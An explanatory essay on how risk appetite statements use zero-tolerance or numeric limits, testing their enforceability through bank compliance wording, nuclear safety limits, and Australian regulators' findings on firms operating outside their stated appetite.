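# Zero-Tolerance and Numeric Risk Appetite Statements for Catastrophic Outcomes

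## What a risk appetite statement is and what makes a limit enforceable

A risk appetite statement, approved by an organisation's board, sets out how much of each kind of risk the organisation will accept. Banks and insurers write them because their supervisors expect it, and many companies and public bodies outside finance now do too. Most of the risks they cover are losses the organisation would survive. Catastrophes are harder to write about, and industries differ in their approach. Banks often declare zero tolerance, meaning that they accept no instance of an act or outcome, but they do so mainly for fraud and law-breaking. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear stations use a numeric tolerance, which is a maximum probability or frequency for a stated harm. Insurers use a return-period appetite, which caps the loss they expect to reach or exceed once in a stated number of years. Companies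 that build the most capable AI models now discuss harms as severe as human extinction, but they have mostly adopted neither zero tolerance nor a number. Whether either form could give them an enforceable limit depends on how the board's statement is translated into constraints on employees' decisions.

### Capacity, appetite, tolerance, limit, indicator

People often measure risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. By that measure, a plant whose leaks kill one worker every ten years on average has the same risk as a plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a release that kills 1,000 people, since both have 0.1 expected deaths a year. Few people would regard these as the same risk, because the second plant will most likely never hurt anybody. A statement about catastrophes therefore has to specify which harm it covers and how likely that harm is allowed to be.

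The standard terms come from the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The Board, an international body, wanted common definitions because the same terms meant different things across countries and even within one firm. Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take on with its present resources before it reaches the limits set by its capital and liquidity requirements, its systems and expertise, or its obligations to customers and investors. Risk appetite is the total amount and the types of risk it is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits divide the total among business lines, legal entities and categories of risk, and the risk profile is an assessment of the institution's risk exposure at a given moment.

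The $3 billion that a hypothetical bank could lose before falling below its required capital is roughly its risk capacity. Its directors will accept a loss of $1 billion in a severe year (its risk appetite) and allow the corporate lending desk $200 million of that (a limit). If the desk's current loans would lose $150 million in such a year, that figure is part of the bank's risk profile.

Tolerance has no agreed definition. The Financial Stability Board noted that authors use appetite, tolerance and limit with slightly different meanings, and it dropped the term tolerance. Wolters Kluwer (2021) quotes an ISO vocabulary that defines tolerance as the readiness to bear a risk after treating it, and guidance from COSO, an American body that writes on internal control, that defines it as an acceptable variation in outcomes. The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, the British association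 for risk and insurance managers, gives two definitions. The first is the specific maximum for each relevant risk. The second, in the glossary, is the amount of risk an organisation will pursue or retain, which is hard to distinguish from appetite. The first definition is the useful one here. A numeric tolerance is a maximum of this kind, written as a probability or a frequency.

A key risk indicator is a measured quantity that signals how close an organisation is to a limit. The Financial Stability Board mentions indicators only in passing, but Airmic's guide covers them in an appendix. The best indicators track the root causes of a risk, because symptoms appear too late. Airmic's worked example is a company that fears losing its best staff. Resignations and unhappy survey answers are poor indicators because by the time they appear, the employee has left or is about to. The guide identifies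 pay as the root cause and suggests tracking the share of high performers who earn more than the midpoint of their salary band, with thresholds at 90 and 75 per cent. If the share falls below 75 per cent, managers have to take emergency action.

The Financial Stability Board wants risk appetite statements to use both numbers and words. Where a bank can measure a risk, the statement should contain quantities that the bank can add up across the group and divide among its units. Where it cannot, as with reputation or misconduct, the statement should explain why the bank takes or avoids the risk, and set "some form of boundaries or indicators" so that it can be monitored. A footnote adds that limits on such risks should still be measurable, even if only through qualitative assessment. This is sensible advice for reputation, but it also means that a catastrophe with no history of losses is treated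 as a qualitative risk almost by default, and the guidance is loosest for those risks.

### From the board's statement to a consequence

Traders and valve operators don't consult the board's risk appetite statement before acting. The most detailed description of how the statement is supposed to reach them is in guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023), which supervises national banks in the United States. The board or its risk committee approves the statement at least once a year. The quantitative part covers earnings, capital and liquidity, using metrics such as the loss under a stress test, and sets limits at levels that prompt managers to reduce risk before the bank is in danger. Each front line unit, such as a lending business, then gets its own limits, which together should keep the bank within the limits in the statement.

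The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), international guidance for banks, makes business units accountable for the day-to-day management of the risks they take, with an independent risk function to check them and internal auditors to check both. At the American banks, the units report on their limits to the risk function and the risk function reports to the board, each at least quarterly.

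When a unit breaches a limit, the Financial Stability Board expects the unit's head to tell the chief risk officer promptly. The chief risk officer should then tell the chief executive and the board if the breach could push the whole institution past its risk appetite. The OCC wants banks to sort breaches by severity, set rules for when and how staff inform the board, the auditors and the OCC, and describe in writing how they have resolved or will resolve each breach. Consequences should reflect the size of breaches and how often they recur. For the Basel Committee, consequences include disciplinary action for excessive risk-taking and possible dismissal for senior managers who do not adhere to the bank's risk appetite.

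The chain can also fail at the top. The Financial Stability Board observed that at some institutions senior managers approve the statement and the board only receives it, and that these boards tend to understand it less well than boards that approve it themselves. All three bodies expect a breach to lead to action, but they let the bank decide which action. A bank could therefore report a breach, explain it, discipline a trader and carry on with the same business.

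### One hazard written three ways

A chemical company stores a toxic gas near a town. Its board could write any of these sentences (the figures are invented, and regulators have their own ways of choosing real ones):

- Zero tolerance: "We accept no release of toxic gas beyond the site fence."
- Numeric tolerance: "The chance of a release that kills anyone outside the fence must stay below 1 in 100,000 a year."
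- Return-period appetite: "The loss from gas releases that we expect to reach or exceed once in 200 years must stay below £50 million."

Under the first, the site manager would investigate every gas leak, however small, as a failure, and would have to ask whether the company can store the gas at all. Under the second, the manager would commission an estimate of how often each valve, pipe and alarm fails, and add safeguards until the estimate fell below the limit. Under the third, the manager would try to reduce the largest bills by storing less gas or buying insurance.

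The second and third sentences set similar limits. If the once-in-200-years loss is below £50 million, then the yearly chance of losing £50 million or more is below 1 in 200. Both forms fix a point on the curve that relates the size of a loss to its frequency. A numeric tolerance caps how often a given harm may happen, while a return-period appetite caps how severe the harm may be at a given frequency. Over fifty years of operation, the chance of at least one once-in-200-years loss is about 22 per cent, so such a loss is less rare than the ���once in 200 years" label suggests.

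They differ mainly in whose harm they count. Return-period appetites usually measure money that the organisation itself would lose. Airmic describes insurance as a way to keep a company's maximum probable losses under its thresholds. Insurance does this for the company, but it doesn't make people downwind of a storage tank any less likely to die.

None of the three sentences gives the night-shift operator an instruction. The company also needs an operational limit, which is a threshold on something staff can observe and control. When the limit is breached, a named person must act. For example, a rule could require the shift supervisor to stop filling the tank when its pressure reaches 8 bar.

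### Limits on acts and limits on outcomes

The 8-bar rule is a limit on acts, meaning what people do or a condition they control, whereas a ban on releases beyond the fence is a limit on outcomes, meaning the harm itself. A supervisor can follow every rule and still have a leak because a weld failed, or switch off the alarms for years without having one. The rarer the outcome, the less a clean record proves. If the true chance of a fatal release were 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times what the statement above permits, the plant would still have a 97 per cent chance of running for thirty years without one.

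Nuclear regulation shows how to turn a limit on outcomes into a limit that operators can measure. The public cares about the release of radioactivity, but according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a reactor's "safety limits" are limits on process variables that protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, says the values come from the plant's safety analysis. If that analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that pressure becomes a limit attached to the operating licence. Operators can then check the pressure against the limit without repeating the analysis of outcomes.

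The required response is equally definite, and much more so than in any bank guideline described above. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the eCFR text requires the operating company to shut it down, notify the regulator and keep it shut until the regulator authorises a restart. Lesser departures have set timetables. Under NRC wording from 1980, a unit that could not meet its operating conditions, or the fallback actions attached to them, had to reach hot standby within 1 hour, hot shutdown within the next 6 hours and cold shutdown within the following 30, unless staff corrected the problem in time.

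### Five tests of enforceability

The contrast between the bank and the reactor suggests what to ask of any limit, whichever form the statement above it takes.

1. Can someone see a breach before the harm happens? High tank pressure passes, and a death outside the fence does not. A calculated frequency passes only if the calculation responds to changes at the plant and somebody repeats it often enough to notice them.

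2. Does a breach oblige a named person to stop or change something? A duty to report or to discuss falls short of this. So does a duty that rests on "management" in general, because each manager can suppose that another one will act.

3. Can an outsider check it? Internal auditors are independent of the business units but work for the same company. APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), the Australian rule for banks and insurers, requires firms to notify the regulator of any significant breach of their risk framework. That helps, though it still relies on the firm to notice and to tell. An inspector who can read the gauge is in a stronger position.

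4. Does a sanction follow? Inside the firm this may mean lost pay or dismissal. From outside, it takes legal power. The American guidelines have some behind them: the OCC's *Safety and Soundness Standards* (2023) provide for compliance plans, orders to correct deficiencies and enforcement of those orders. Such backing can be thin or can shrink. The European Central Bank has confirmed, by the account in PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, that its supervisory publications create no duties beyond existing law, and that a bank's departure from one of its guides should not by itself bring a reaction. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to apply its guidelines from $700 billion in assets upwards, where the threshold had been $50 billion.

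5. Can the organisation in fact stay within the limit? Airmic wants risk appetite to be "measurable, practical and achievable" and warns against wording that produces artificial breaches. If ordinary work breaks a limit every week, managers will either ignore it or raise it. Raising a limit can be legitimate. The Financial Stability Board lets a unit have a higher one if the institution cuts risk elsewhere or has room to spare. But a limit that moves whenever someone reaches it constrains nobody.

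A limit can pass some of these tests and fail others. An outsider can easily use a gas detector to check the ban on any release beyond the fence, and a court can fine the company for a violation, but the detector sounds only after gas has escaped. The numeric tolerance might give years of warning, but an outsider has to either redo the engineering analysis or trust the company's.

The tests are harder to apply to extinction-level harm than to a gas leak. Extinction-level harm means an outcome that kills all or nearly all people, or one that permanently ends human control of the future, even if many people live on. The bank definitions were not designed for such outcomes. Risk capacity depends on an institution's own resources and obligations, and a company can lose no more than everything it has, so extinction and an ordinary bankruptcy look much alike in its accounts. Escalation, audit and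 punishment also require living people who are able to carry them out. An enforceable limit on such harm therefore has to apply to acts or to precursors, the observable events or conditions that must usually come before the catastrophe.

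## How banks use zero-tolerance wording for conduct and compliance risk

Banks apply zero tolerance mainly to acts, such as laundering money, paying bribes or dealing with people under government sanctions. In its *Risk review and Capital review*, part of its annual report for 2025, Standard Chartered states that it has "no appetite for breaches of laws and regulations related to Financial Crime", and none for breaches of other regulations. It qualifies both statements by adding that "while incidents are unwanted, they cannot be entirely avoided". In a footnote, the bank says that, "in line with market practice", it does not apply a zero-tolerance approach to fraud. Since the statement itself contains only the words "no appetite", the bank evidently treats that phrase as equivalent to "zero tolerance".

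The concession is realistic. Suppose a bank checks 10 million payments a year against lists of sanctioned people and companies, and wrongly lets through one in every million. It should expect ten breaches a year. If the misses are independent, its chance of a year without a breach is about 1 in 22,000.

But the concession that some breaches will happen is hard to reconcile with a limit. A bank that has no appetite for breaches but expects ten of them has expressed a wish. Standard Chartered attaches the same concession to its statement on cyber attacks, where it sets no zero limit and aims only to prevent "material harm". Neither statement gives the number of breaches the board would tolerate before closing a line of business.

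### What the banks set at zero

Cambridge and Counties Bank (CCB), a small British lender, goes further than Standard Chartered. In its *2024 Annual Report*, CCB declares the same zero tolerance for late replies to regulators and breaches of its gifts and hospitality policy as for breaches of regulations and legislation. The bank also states a "low appetite" for legal and regulatory risk as a whole and acknowledges that "operational errors can occur". These statements are compatible if "low" describes how much chance of a breach the bank accepts and "zero" describes how it will treat a breach that occurs, but the bank doesn't explain them that way.

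CCB has zero tolerance for any breach of the laws, regulations and guidance on money laundering, and for bribery and internal fraud. For tax evasion, its zero tolerance covers only "deliberate facilitation", so it does not apply to an employee who unwittingly helps a customer evade tax.

HSBC applied the test of intention more broadly. In an *Annual Financial Report* that appears to date from early 2024, it said it had no appetite for "deliberately or knowingly causing detriment to consumers" or "incurring a breach of ...". It is unclear whether "deliberately or knowingly" also applies to regulatory breaches. If it does, an accidental breach is within appetite; otherwise, every breach is outside it.

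A bank can limit a zero-tolerance statement by severity instead of intention. Standard Chartered accepts some uncertainty in its financial models but has no appetite for "material adverse implications" from errors in them. It treats misconduct similarly but does not state zero appetite. Under operational risk, it seeks to ensure that events, including those related to the conduct of business, do not cause the bank material harm. A bank could also write "systemic" instead of "material", and count only recurring breaches caused by a faulty control.

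The wording determines which events count as failures. In the table, "yes" means that a hypothetical event would exceed the bank's stated appetite.

| Event | Zero for every breach | Zero for deliberate breaches | Zero for material breaches | Zero for knowing facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk forgets a regulator's letter and replies a day late | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software misses a misspelt name, and one small payment reaches a sanctioned company | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
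| The same fault lets 5,000 such payments through over two years | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A banker helps one client hide a modest income from the tax authority | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

A bank that sets only deliberate breaches at zero would leave out the 5,000 payments, by far the most serious of the accidents. Setting only "material" breaches at zero would leave out a small crime that a banker committed on purpose. Zero for every breach covers all four events, but no large bank can stay within it. Zero for deliberate breaches is at least achievable, because employees can choose not to commit them. But these breaches are hard to prove, because someone has to establish what an employee knew, usually long after the money has moved.

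NatWest Group's *Risk and capital management*, from its 2025 annual report, does not use zero-tolerance wording for compliance, conduct or financial crime risk. For each, the bank refers to its general framework of qualitative statements backed by limits and triggers. It reviews data to judge whether financial crime risk is "within appetite", a phrase that would be awkward if the appetite were zero.

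### From the board's sentence to a held payment

A ban on sending money to sanctioned companies falls under Standard Chartered's financial-crime statement. There are several steps between the board and the person who releases a payment. Standard Chartered describes some of these steps, and other banks describe the rest.

Once the board has approved the statement, the compliance function writes policies and standards on what staff may not do, and oversees the controls that business units operate. These controls include checking clients' identities and screening names against sanctions lists. In a typical system, software compares the names on each payment with the lists and holds any payment with a match until an analyst clears or rejects it. The hold is an operational limit, and zero tolerance applies most literally at this point because no analyst may release a payment that they know to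 be prohibited.

Some payments will get through anyway. CCB logs internal compliance breaches, regulatory breaches and conflicts of interest, and encourages staff to report their own. It investigates material breaches and reports them to the board's risk and compliance committee. The bank doesn't define "material", so whoever classifies the log entries has much influence over what the directors hear.

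The bank then turns the log into a measure of its overall position. Standard Chartered uses metrics with thresholds to support its statements, and NatWest Group uses limits and triggers, but neither bank gives the values for financial crime. In a hypothetical example, a bank counts the sanctions breaches that it has to report to the authorities. If there are three in a quarter, the indicator turns amber, and the head of compliance must explain them and propose a remedy. If there are six, it turns red, and the matter goes to the board's risk committee.

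At Standard Chartered, reports on financial crime go to the compliance function and to country, business, senior management and board committees. At HSBC's Hong Kong subsidiary, the risk committee reviews management's assessment of risk against the appetite statement and scrutinises the actions managers propose. It met five times in 2025, about once every ten weeks, whereas an analyst can stop a payment in seconds. Such a committee can demand a better plan, but nothing in these descriptions obliges it to suspend the business, whereas a nuclear operator must shut down a reactor that exceeds a safety limit.

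Consequences for individuals are clearer. Employees who fall short of NatWest Group's code of conduct face disciplinary procedures, and the bank notifies the authorities where appropriate. It can also adjust an employee's variable pay, through the ordinary performance process or a separate accountability review. CCB's chief risk officer writes an annual report on conduct that informs pay policy, and the bank links all its variable pay schemes to customer satisfaction. Customer satisfaction is a looser measure of conduct, since the bank may satisfy customers it should have turned away.

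The heaviest sanctions come from outside the bank. In September 2025, a US court ended an independent monitor's supervision of NatWest Markets, a subsidiary of NatWest Group, but extended its probation under a plea agreement until December 2026. The bank now reports on its compliance programme directly to the Department of Justice.

### Where a number comes back

Under the invented triggers, the indicator stays green if the bank has two reportable breaches in a quarter. The board then receives a report that two breaches are within its appetite, even though it has no appetite for breaches.

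A bank can declare zero tolerance and still set a threshold for reporting breaches to directors without being hypocritical, as long as it doesn't treat breaches below the threshold as permitted. The published statement would read the same either way, so the difference lies in how staff respond to those breaches. If they investigate each one, repair the control that failed and discipline anyone at fault, the threshold only determines when directors are told. If they record the breach and carry on because the count is below the threshold, the bank is allowing a quota of breaches.

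Banks also use numbers in other compliance decisions, usually less formally. For example, a bank must decide how closely a name must resemble an entry on a sanctions list before its software holds the payment. A low threshold stops thousands of innocent payments and overwhelms the analysts, while a high one lets more misspelt names through. Whichever threshold it chooses, the bank accepts some rate of missed matches, even if nobody calculates it. Staffing decisions have a similar effect. Standard Chartered allocates resources to financial crime according to the level of risk, which is sensible but means that it checks less closely where it thinks a breach is less likely.

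The choice of customers matters at least as much. CCB accepts some customers it rates as high risk, but only after the officer responsible for reporting suspected money laundering approves them, and that officer reviews them every year. These customers are more likely than others to involve the bank in a breach. A bank that wanted to minimise breaches above all else would refuse them all, so CCB has evidently decided that some are worth the added risk.

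Standard Chartered's rules for operational risk, which also govern its financial-crime controls, allow "risk acceptances", in which managers can accept a risk above the acceptable threshold if they have a plan to treat it. The board's statement contains no such exception.

A count of breaches is a late signal, so a bank can instead set thresholds on its controls, such as the share of alerts that analysts review within a day or the number of customer files overdue for a check. These measures are called key risk indicators, and CCB's executive committee owns those for financial crime. A bank might require analysts to review 98 per cent of alerts on time and treat 95 per cent as an emergency. A late review does not imply that anyone broke the law, so the board can tolerate a nonzero number without appearing to condone law-breaking. The threshold still limits the chance of a breach, but the bank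 cannot say by how much unless it knows how many breaches follow from late reviews.

### Why banks keep the zero

If banks already use numbers throughout the system, a board could publish a numeric appetite. The most obvious reason not to is that no number of sanctions offences is legal, and a board paper that accepted ten a year could be used against the bank if a prosecutor obtained it. Standard Chartered's definition of risk capacity, the upper limit on its risk appetite, also supports leaving the number out. The bank reaches its capacity at the point where it would fail to meet the expectations of regulators and law enforcement agencies. Under that definition, a deliberate offence exceeds the bank's capacity, so the board cannot set an appetite for it.

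Zero-tolerance wording also helps prevent staff from treating risk appetite as an allowance for breaches. Suppose a manager's largest client threatens to leave unless the bank sends one payment to a sanctioned supplier. If the bank's appetite were five breaches a year and it had recorded only two, the manager could argue that there was room for a third. An appetite of zero rules out that argument, however much the client is worth. Standard Chartered reinforces its zero-tolerance wording with a general rule that the bank will not compromise its risk appetite to pursue revenue growth or higher returns.

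Banks also have an economic reason for zero-tolerance wording. A bank accepts losses on loans because lending earns interest, and a bank that never had a bad loan would probably be turning away good borrowers. Bribery and money laundering bring in no income that the bank may lawfully keep, so no amount of either is worth accepting. The argument is weaker for accidental breaches, because they arise from payments and accounts that do earn money, and a bank could reduce them by doing less of that business.

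The fraud exemption fits this account. Standard Chartered cites only market practice as its reason, but outsiders commit much of the fraud that banks deal with by deceiving the bank or its customers. A bank can reduce this fraud by blocking more payments, but that also delays honest ones, and at some point the delays do more harm than the fraud. Banks don't face this trade-off with employees who steal. CCB makes the same distinction, applying zero tolerance to internal fraud but not external fraud. Both banks seem to use zero tolerance for acts they can order someone not to commit, and to avoid it for acts that outsiders control. The main exception is accidental rule breaches, for which both banks set zero tolerance even though no order can prevent them.

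### The critics, and what survives

Norman Marks, a retired chief risk officer, argues in *Are Your Risk Appetite Statements Compliance Exercises?* that stating a low or even nil appetite for compliance or safety failures cannot be meaningful, because the likelihood of failure is never zero. Organisations used budgets, credit limits, approval rules and ethics policies to restrain their managers long before anyone wrote risk appetite statements. Marks would have the statement set out which of these policies and limits apply to each area of risk and how the organisation handles exceptions.

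Speakers at the OpRisk Europe conference in London argued that risk appetite statements are useful only if the rest of the business accepts them, and that zero tolerance may not always be a helpful attitude (Risk.net, *Get full buy-in for risk appetite, conference told*). David Kenny, then head of operational risk at State Street Global Markets, warned of a disconnect between the corporate level and the business level. Under the invented triggers, for example, directors could believe that they have allowed nothing while the compliance team works to a threshold of three.

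*A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) makes a more theoretical objection, that the term itself is a category error. In this view, people have appetites for rewards, and a risk is either a threat to a reward or something they put up with to get it. A sensible manager offered the same reward at two levels of risk takes the lower, unless an instruction to have a higher risk appetite has confused them. Marshall et al. fear that talk of appetite leads managers to value risk for its own sake.

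"No appetite" largely avoids this objection, since it can hardly make anyone want a compliance breach. But as a description of what the board wants, it is trivially true, because no board wants its bank to launder money, including the boards of banks that have done so. The phrase omits the more important information, which is how much risk of money laundering the bank will accept to get what it does want.

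Marshall and colleagues also worry that limiting risk-taking could move some of it to where it is harder to see. They cite the theory of risk compensation, which holds that people who feel safer or more constrained take extra risks elsewhere to restore the level they prefer. They also cite Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which describes how an organisation can drift away from its standards in small steps, and suggest that firms may enforce their risk limits loosely when nobody is sure what the limits measure. These arguments rest on theory rather than measurements of banks, and they concern risk appetite in general, but they apply with some force to a zero appetite that a bank expects to exceed. Staff who face blame for every breach have a motive to classify one as immaterial or leave it out of the log, and managers who see the bank exceed its stated appetite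 every quarter may stop treating that as a warning. Marshall and colleagues still regard risk appetite as a valuable tool that needs further development.

The best reply to Marks is that a zero can be a rule about choices instead of a forecast. A hospital can forbid its surgeons to operate drunk, and dismiss those who do, without predicting that none ever will. Marks's own proposal needs a rule of this kind, because he would let managers exceed limits when the business need or the reward justifies it. That is reasonable for a credit limit or a budget, but not for bribery, where a larger reward makes the offence worse. For deliberate acts, then, "no appetite" means that no one may trade the act against profit or grant an exception.

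The reply does not apply to accidents. No employee chooses a software fault, so a rule about choices cannot prevent one. The useful questions are how often the software fails and how much the bank will spend to make it fail less, and both need numerical answers. Standard Chartered's sentence covers both the banker who knowingly helps a sanctioned client and the program that misses a misspelt name, and the bank does not distinguish between them when it concedes that incidents will happen. The board could easily split the sentence, forbidding knowing breaches outright and publishing the maximum error rate it will accept from its controls, together with what the bank will do if they exceed it. It would then have to defend that rate in public, which may be why none of these banks has done so.

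## What happened when banks were measured against a limit of zero

Banks publish their risk appetite statements but seldom publish how well they keep to them. Australia is the main exception. After a royal commission exposed serious governance failures in the financial sector, the government funded a closer review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets. ASIC obtained more than 29,000 documents under legal notice from seven large firms (AMP, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, Insurance Australia Group, IOOF, National Australia Bank and Westpac) and interviewed 60 directors and executives. It published the *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* in October 2019.

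The review covered non-financial risk, meaning the risk of failed processes, misconduct and rule-breaking. It concentrated on compliance risk, where banks most often use zero-tolerance wording. ASIC did not link its findings to named firms, and it gave each firm a new random letter in every chart, so readers cannot follow a firm from one chart to the next.

### Months and years outside appetite

At one firm, ASIC compared three financial risks with three non-financial risks over 2017 and 2018. All three financial risks stayed within the board's appetite for the full 24 months. Two of the non-financial risks were outside it for the whole period, and the third was close to the limit throughout.

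Another firm had a similar split in September 2018, when 62 per cent of its non-financial risk metrics were outside appetite or approaching that point, compared with 6 per cent of its financial risk metrics. One non-financial risk stayed outside appetite for 30 months in a row, and another moved in and out of appetite over 30 months. ASIC concluded that being outside appetite for non-financial risk was "the norm – not the exception" at several of the seven firms.

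Many firms told ASIC that they had been outside appetite for a long time and would need more time to get back, and several said they could not find people with the right expertise. At the firm with two risks outside appetite for 24 months, the minutes show the board's risk committee discussing particular compliance problems, but contain no clear evidence that it pressed for an urgent return to appetite. Minutes are weak evidence of what directors said, and ASIC found most of them brief and formulaic. But ASIC's chair, Shipton (2019), said of the firms overall in *Launch of ASIC's report on director and officer oversight of non-financial risk* that management had operated outside appetite for months or years "without any serious attempt by boards to rein them in".

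ASIC advises boards to consider whether to stop the practices that put the company outside its risk appetite if management has no timely plan to return within it. This is much milder than the shutdown rule for nuclear reactors. One firm did say it would change how it provided certain products if it expected to be outside its appetite for long.

### Zeros that were always broken, and zeros nobody counted

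In describing their compliance appetites, some firms said that they complied with all laws or required full compliance. Others said they had no appetite for intentional, deliberate or negligent breaches, or described their tolerance as extremely limited and shrinking. One firm called compliance appetite "not applicable" to the listed parent company and left the matter to its subsidiaries.

Firms that demanded full compliance were among those that consistently operated outside their risk appetite. This is to be expected, since large firms make mistakes, but it makes the limit useless as a signal. Suppose a bank averages four accidental breaches a month, each independent of the others. It would exceed a limit of zero in 98 months out of 100. If a software fault doubled the average to eight, the bank would exceed the limit in practically every month, and directors who looked only at whether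 the indicator was red would notice almost no change. With a limit of eight a month, the bank would exceed it about once in four years at the old rate and in two months out of five at the new one, which would give directors a reason to ask what had happened.

A firm can keep to a limit of zero that covers only deliberate breaches, but it cannot easily tell whether it has. ASIC found that firms which defined their appetite by how breaches came about mostly did not measure this. One firm had no appetite for "deliberate, material or notable systemic breaches", but it had a metric only for material breaches and none for deliberate or systemic ones. The firm could not have used that metric to tell a banker knowingly breaking the law from a clerk making an equally large mistake.

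ASIC doubted whether a risk appetite should refer to causes at all, rather than only to outcomes. Referring to causes seems right for deliberate breaches, because employees can choose not to commit them, but the firm then has to distinguish those breaches from accidents. Whoever investigates a breach would record whether anyone knew it was unlawful, and the board would receive separate counts of deliberate and accidental breaches.

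The other measures of non-financial risk were also limited. One firm had 88 metrics for financial risk, divided by country, product and subsidiary, but only 14 for non-financial risk, most of them totals for the whole group. Another had three metrics for compliance risk: new reportable breaches of the law, breaches of certain policies, and an internal compliance measure. Most of the metrics ASIC saw counted breaches that had already happened. A few firms had begun to track precursors, such as breaches of internal policy or audit problems that staff had to reopen.

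At one firm, the chief risk officer questioned the accuracy of a compliance metric and suggested that the firm would drop it, but the chair of the board's risk committee defended the metric and knew of no plan to drop it. Board members at two firms could not explain some of their compliance metrics or understood them inconsistently.

ASIC's sharpest criticism was of firms that promise full compliance when they know they have never achieved it, or have been outside their risk appetite for some time. It warned that such a statement can "confuse or even mislead employees and third parties, including regulators". A supervisor who reads that a bank accepts no breaches might reasonably assume that breaches are rare and that each one causes alarm. ASIC accepted that aspirational wording sends a message to staff, but thought that a firm undermines that message unless it backs the wording with strong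 accountability and consequences.

It suggested that boards could revise the stated appetite instead of accepting that the firm would exceed it for a long time. That would make the statement accurate, but it wouldn't help customers unless the firm also changed what it did.

### How far the Australian evidence goes

The sample was small, covering seven firms in one country over about two years in the aftermath of a scandal. ASIC chose these firms because they were large and should have had mature procedures, so smaller firms might have done worse. ASIC did not compare them with firms that used other wording, and because the findings are anonymous, outsiders cannot match each firm's wording to its record.

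The closest comparison is with financial risks, which the same directors oversaw in the same months. But limits on financial risk differ from limits on compliance risk in much more than their wording. Firms have measured credit losses for longer and in finer detail, and they choose limits that they expect to meet. A firm that managed both risks equally well might still breach only its compliance limits, because they are stricter. So the review cannot show that zero-tolerance wording caused the breaches, or that a numeric limit would have prevented them.

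It does show that boards can approve a limit, receive reports for two years that the firm is outside it, and let this continue. The problem extended beyond the seven. APRA, the prudential regulator, asked a wider group of institutions to assess themselves. Its *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* found that these institutions needed to improve their management of non-financial risk and already knew about the weaknesses they acknowledged.

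### Commonwealth Bank had numbers and exceeded them

APRA opened an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, after AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's money-laundering law, took the bank to court. According to *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), the bank's risk appetite statement had five metrics for operational and compliance risk until August 2017. Two of them were the share of incidents that staff failed to log within five business days and the number of days the bank took to report significant breaches to regulators. A bank could break the law often and still do well on both, as long as it logged and reported the breaches promptly.

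The bank then adopted more metrics, with a trigger and a higher limit, both above zero. By December 2017 it rated 11.7 per cent of the key controls over its most serious risks as marginal or unsatisfactory, above its trigger of 10 per cent. For security risks and for resilience risks, the share was above the limit of 20 per cent. Yet at that time the bank was within its appetite for residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied.

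Laker and colleagues worried that totals of this kind could hide a failure in a crucial control. They recommended separate triggers and limits for each kind of risk. As an example of a more useful measure, they cited the number of days the bank took to deal with alerts about suspicious transactions, a financial crime measure it had recently introduced.

More detailed metrics would have helped only if somebody had acted on them. The bank's internal auditors gave its money-laundering controls their worst rating, Red, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they noted that work on a problem from 2013 had not progressed because nobody was responsible for it, and in 2016 they found that many of the earlier problems were still open. Apart from the chair, members of the board's audit committee did not routinely see the full reports and seldom asked for them. The risk committee's papers did not reflect how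 serious the matter was until November 2016. One interviewee told the inquiry that people at the bank had assumed its controls were satisfactory because losses had been low.

This time, an outside regulator sanctioned the bank. APRA (2018) accepted an enforceable undertaking from Commonwealth Bank and, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018), added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement.

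### Being inside appetite was not reassuring either

Seven weeks after ASIC published its report, AUSTRAC sued another of the seven firms, Westpac. In AUSTRAC's *Statement of agreed facts and admissions* (2020), Westpac admitted breaking the money-laundering law during the six years before the suit. According to AICD's *How should directors manage non-financial risk*, a panel that advised the bank said "traffic light" scores against risk appetite were one way to monitor financial crime, but deeper problems also needed routine attention.

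In its review of 2019, ANZ reported no material breaches of its group risk appetite statement, though it acknowledged some shortcomings in non-financial risk. That same year, APRA made the bank hold an extra A$500 million of capital for operational risk. APRA raised the amount to A$750 million in 2024 and to A$1 billion in April 2025, when it also obtained a court-enforceable undertaking from the bank. FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ* attributes the increases to weaknesses that persisted across the bank despite years of supervision.

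In September 2025 ANZ agreed with ASIC to resolve five matters, with penalties totalling A$240 million. Retail Banker International's *ANZ penalised for regulatory breaches* lists the matters. The largest penalty, A$85 million, was for the bank's part in a government bond sale. Others were for unpaid bonus interest on savings accounts, poor handling of customers in hardship, and breaches involving dead customers' estates. A further A$40 million was for inaccurate bond-trading data that the bank gave the government over nearly two years, and for false or misleading annual attestations.

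The case is evidence about appetite statements however they are worded. Whether a bank reports "no material breaches" depends on what it measures and what it regards as material. ANZ reported none in the same year that APRA reached a much less favourable view of the bank's controls.

### A limit that assumes failure

British regulators, by contrast, assume that firms will have outages, such as a bank's customers being unable to make payments, and do not ask firms to declare them unacceptable. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), the main guidance for banks and insurers, starts from this assumption and requires each firm to list its important services and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the most disruption the firm can tolerate, measured in time and, where useful, in other units such as the number of interrupted transactions. International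 guidance from the Basel Committee (2021) also tells banks to assume that disruptions will happen.

To choose the figure, a firm can ask what harm would follow if the service stopped for an hour, a day or a week. The tolerance should be set at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm itself, its policyholders if it is an insurer, or the country's financial stability if the firm is important enough. A separate tolerance under Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rules takes account of intolerable harm to customers and threats to markets. The Bank of England also has a tolerance for the financial system as a whole. Its *Operational resilience of the financial sector* says that the system should complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in severe but plausible scenarios.

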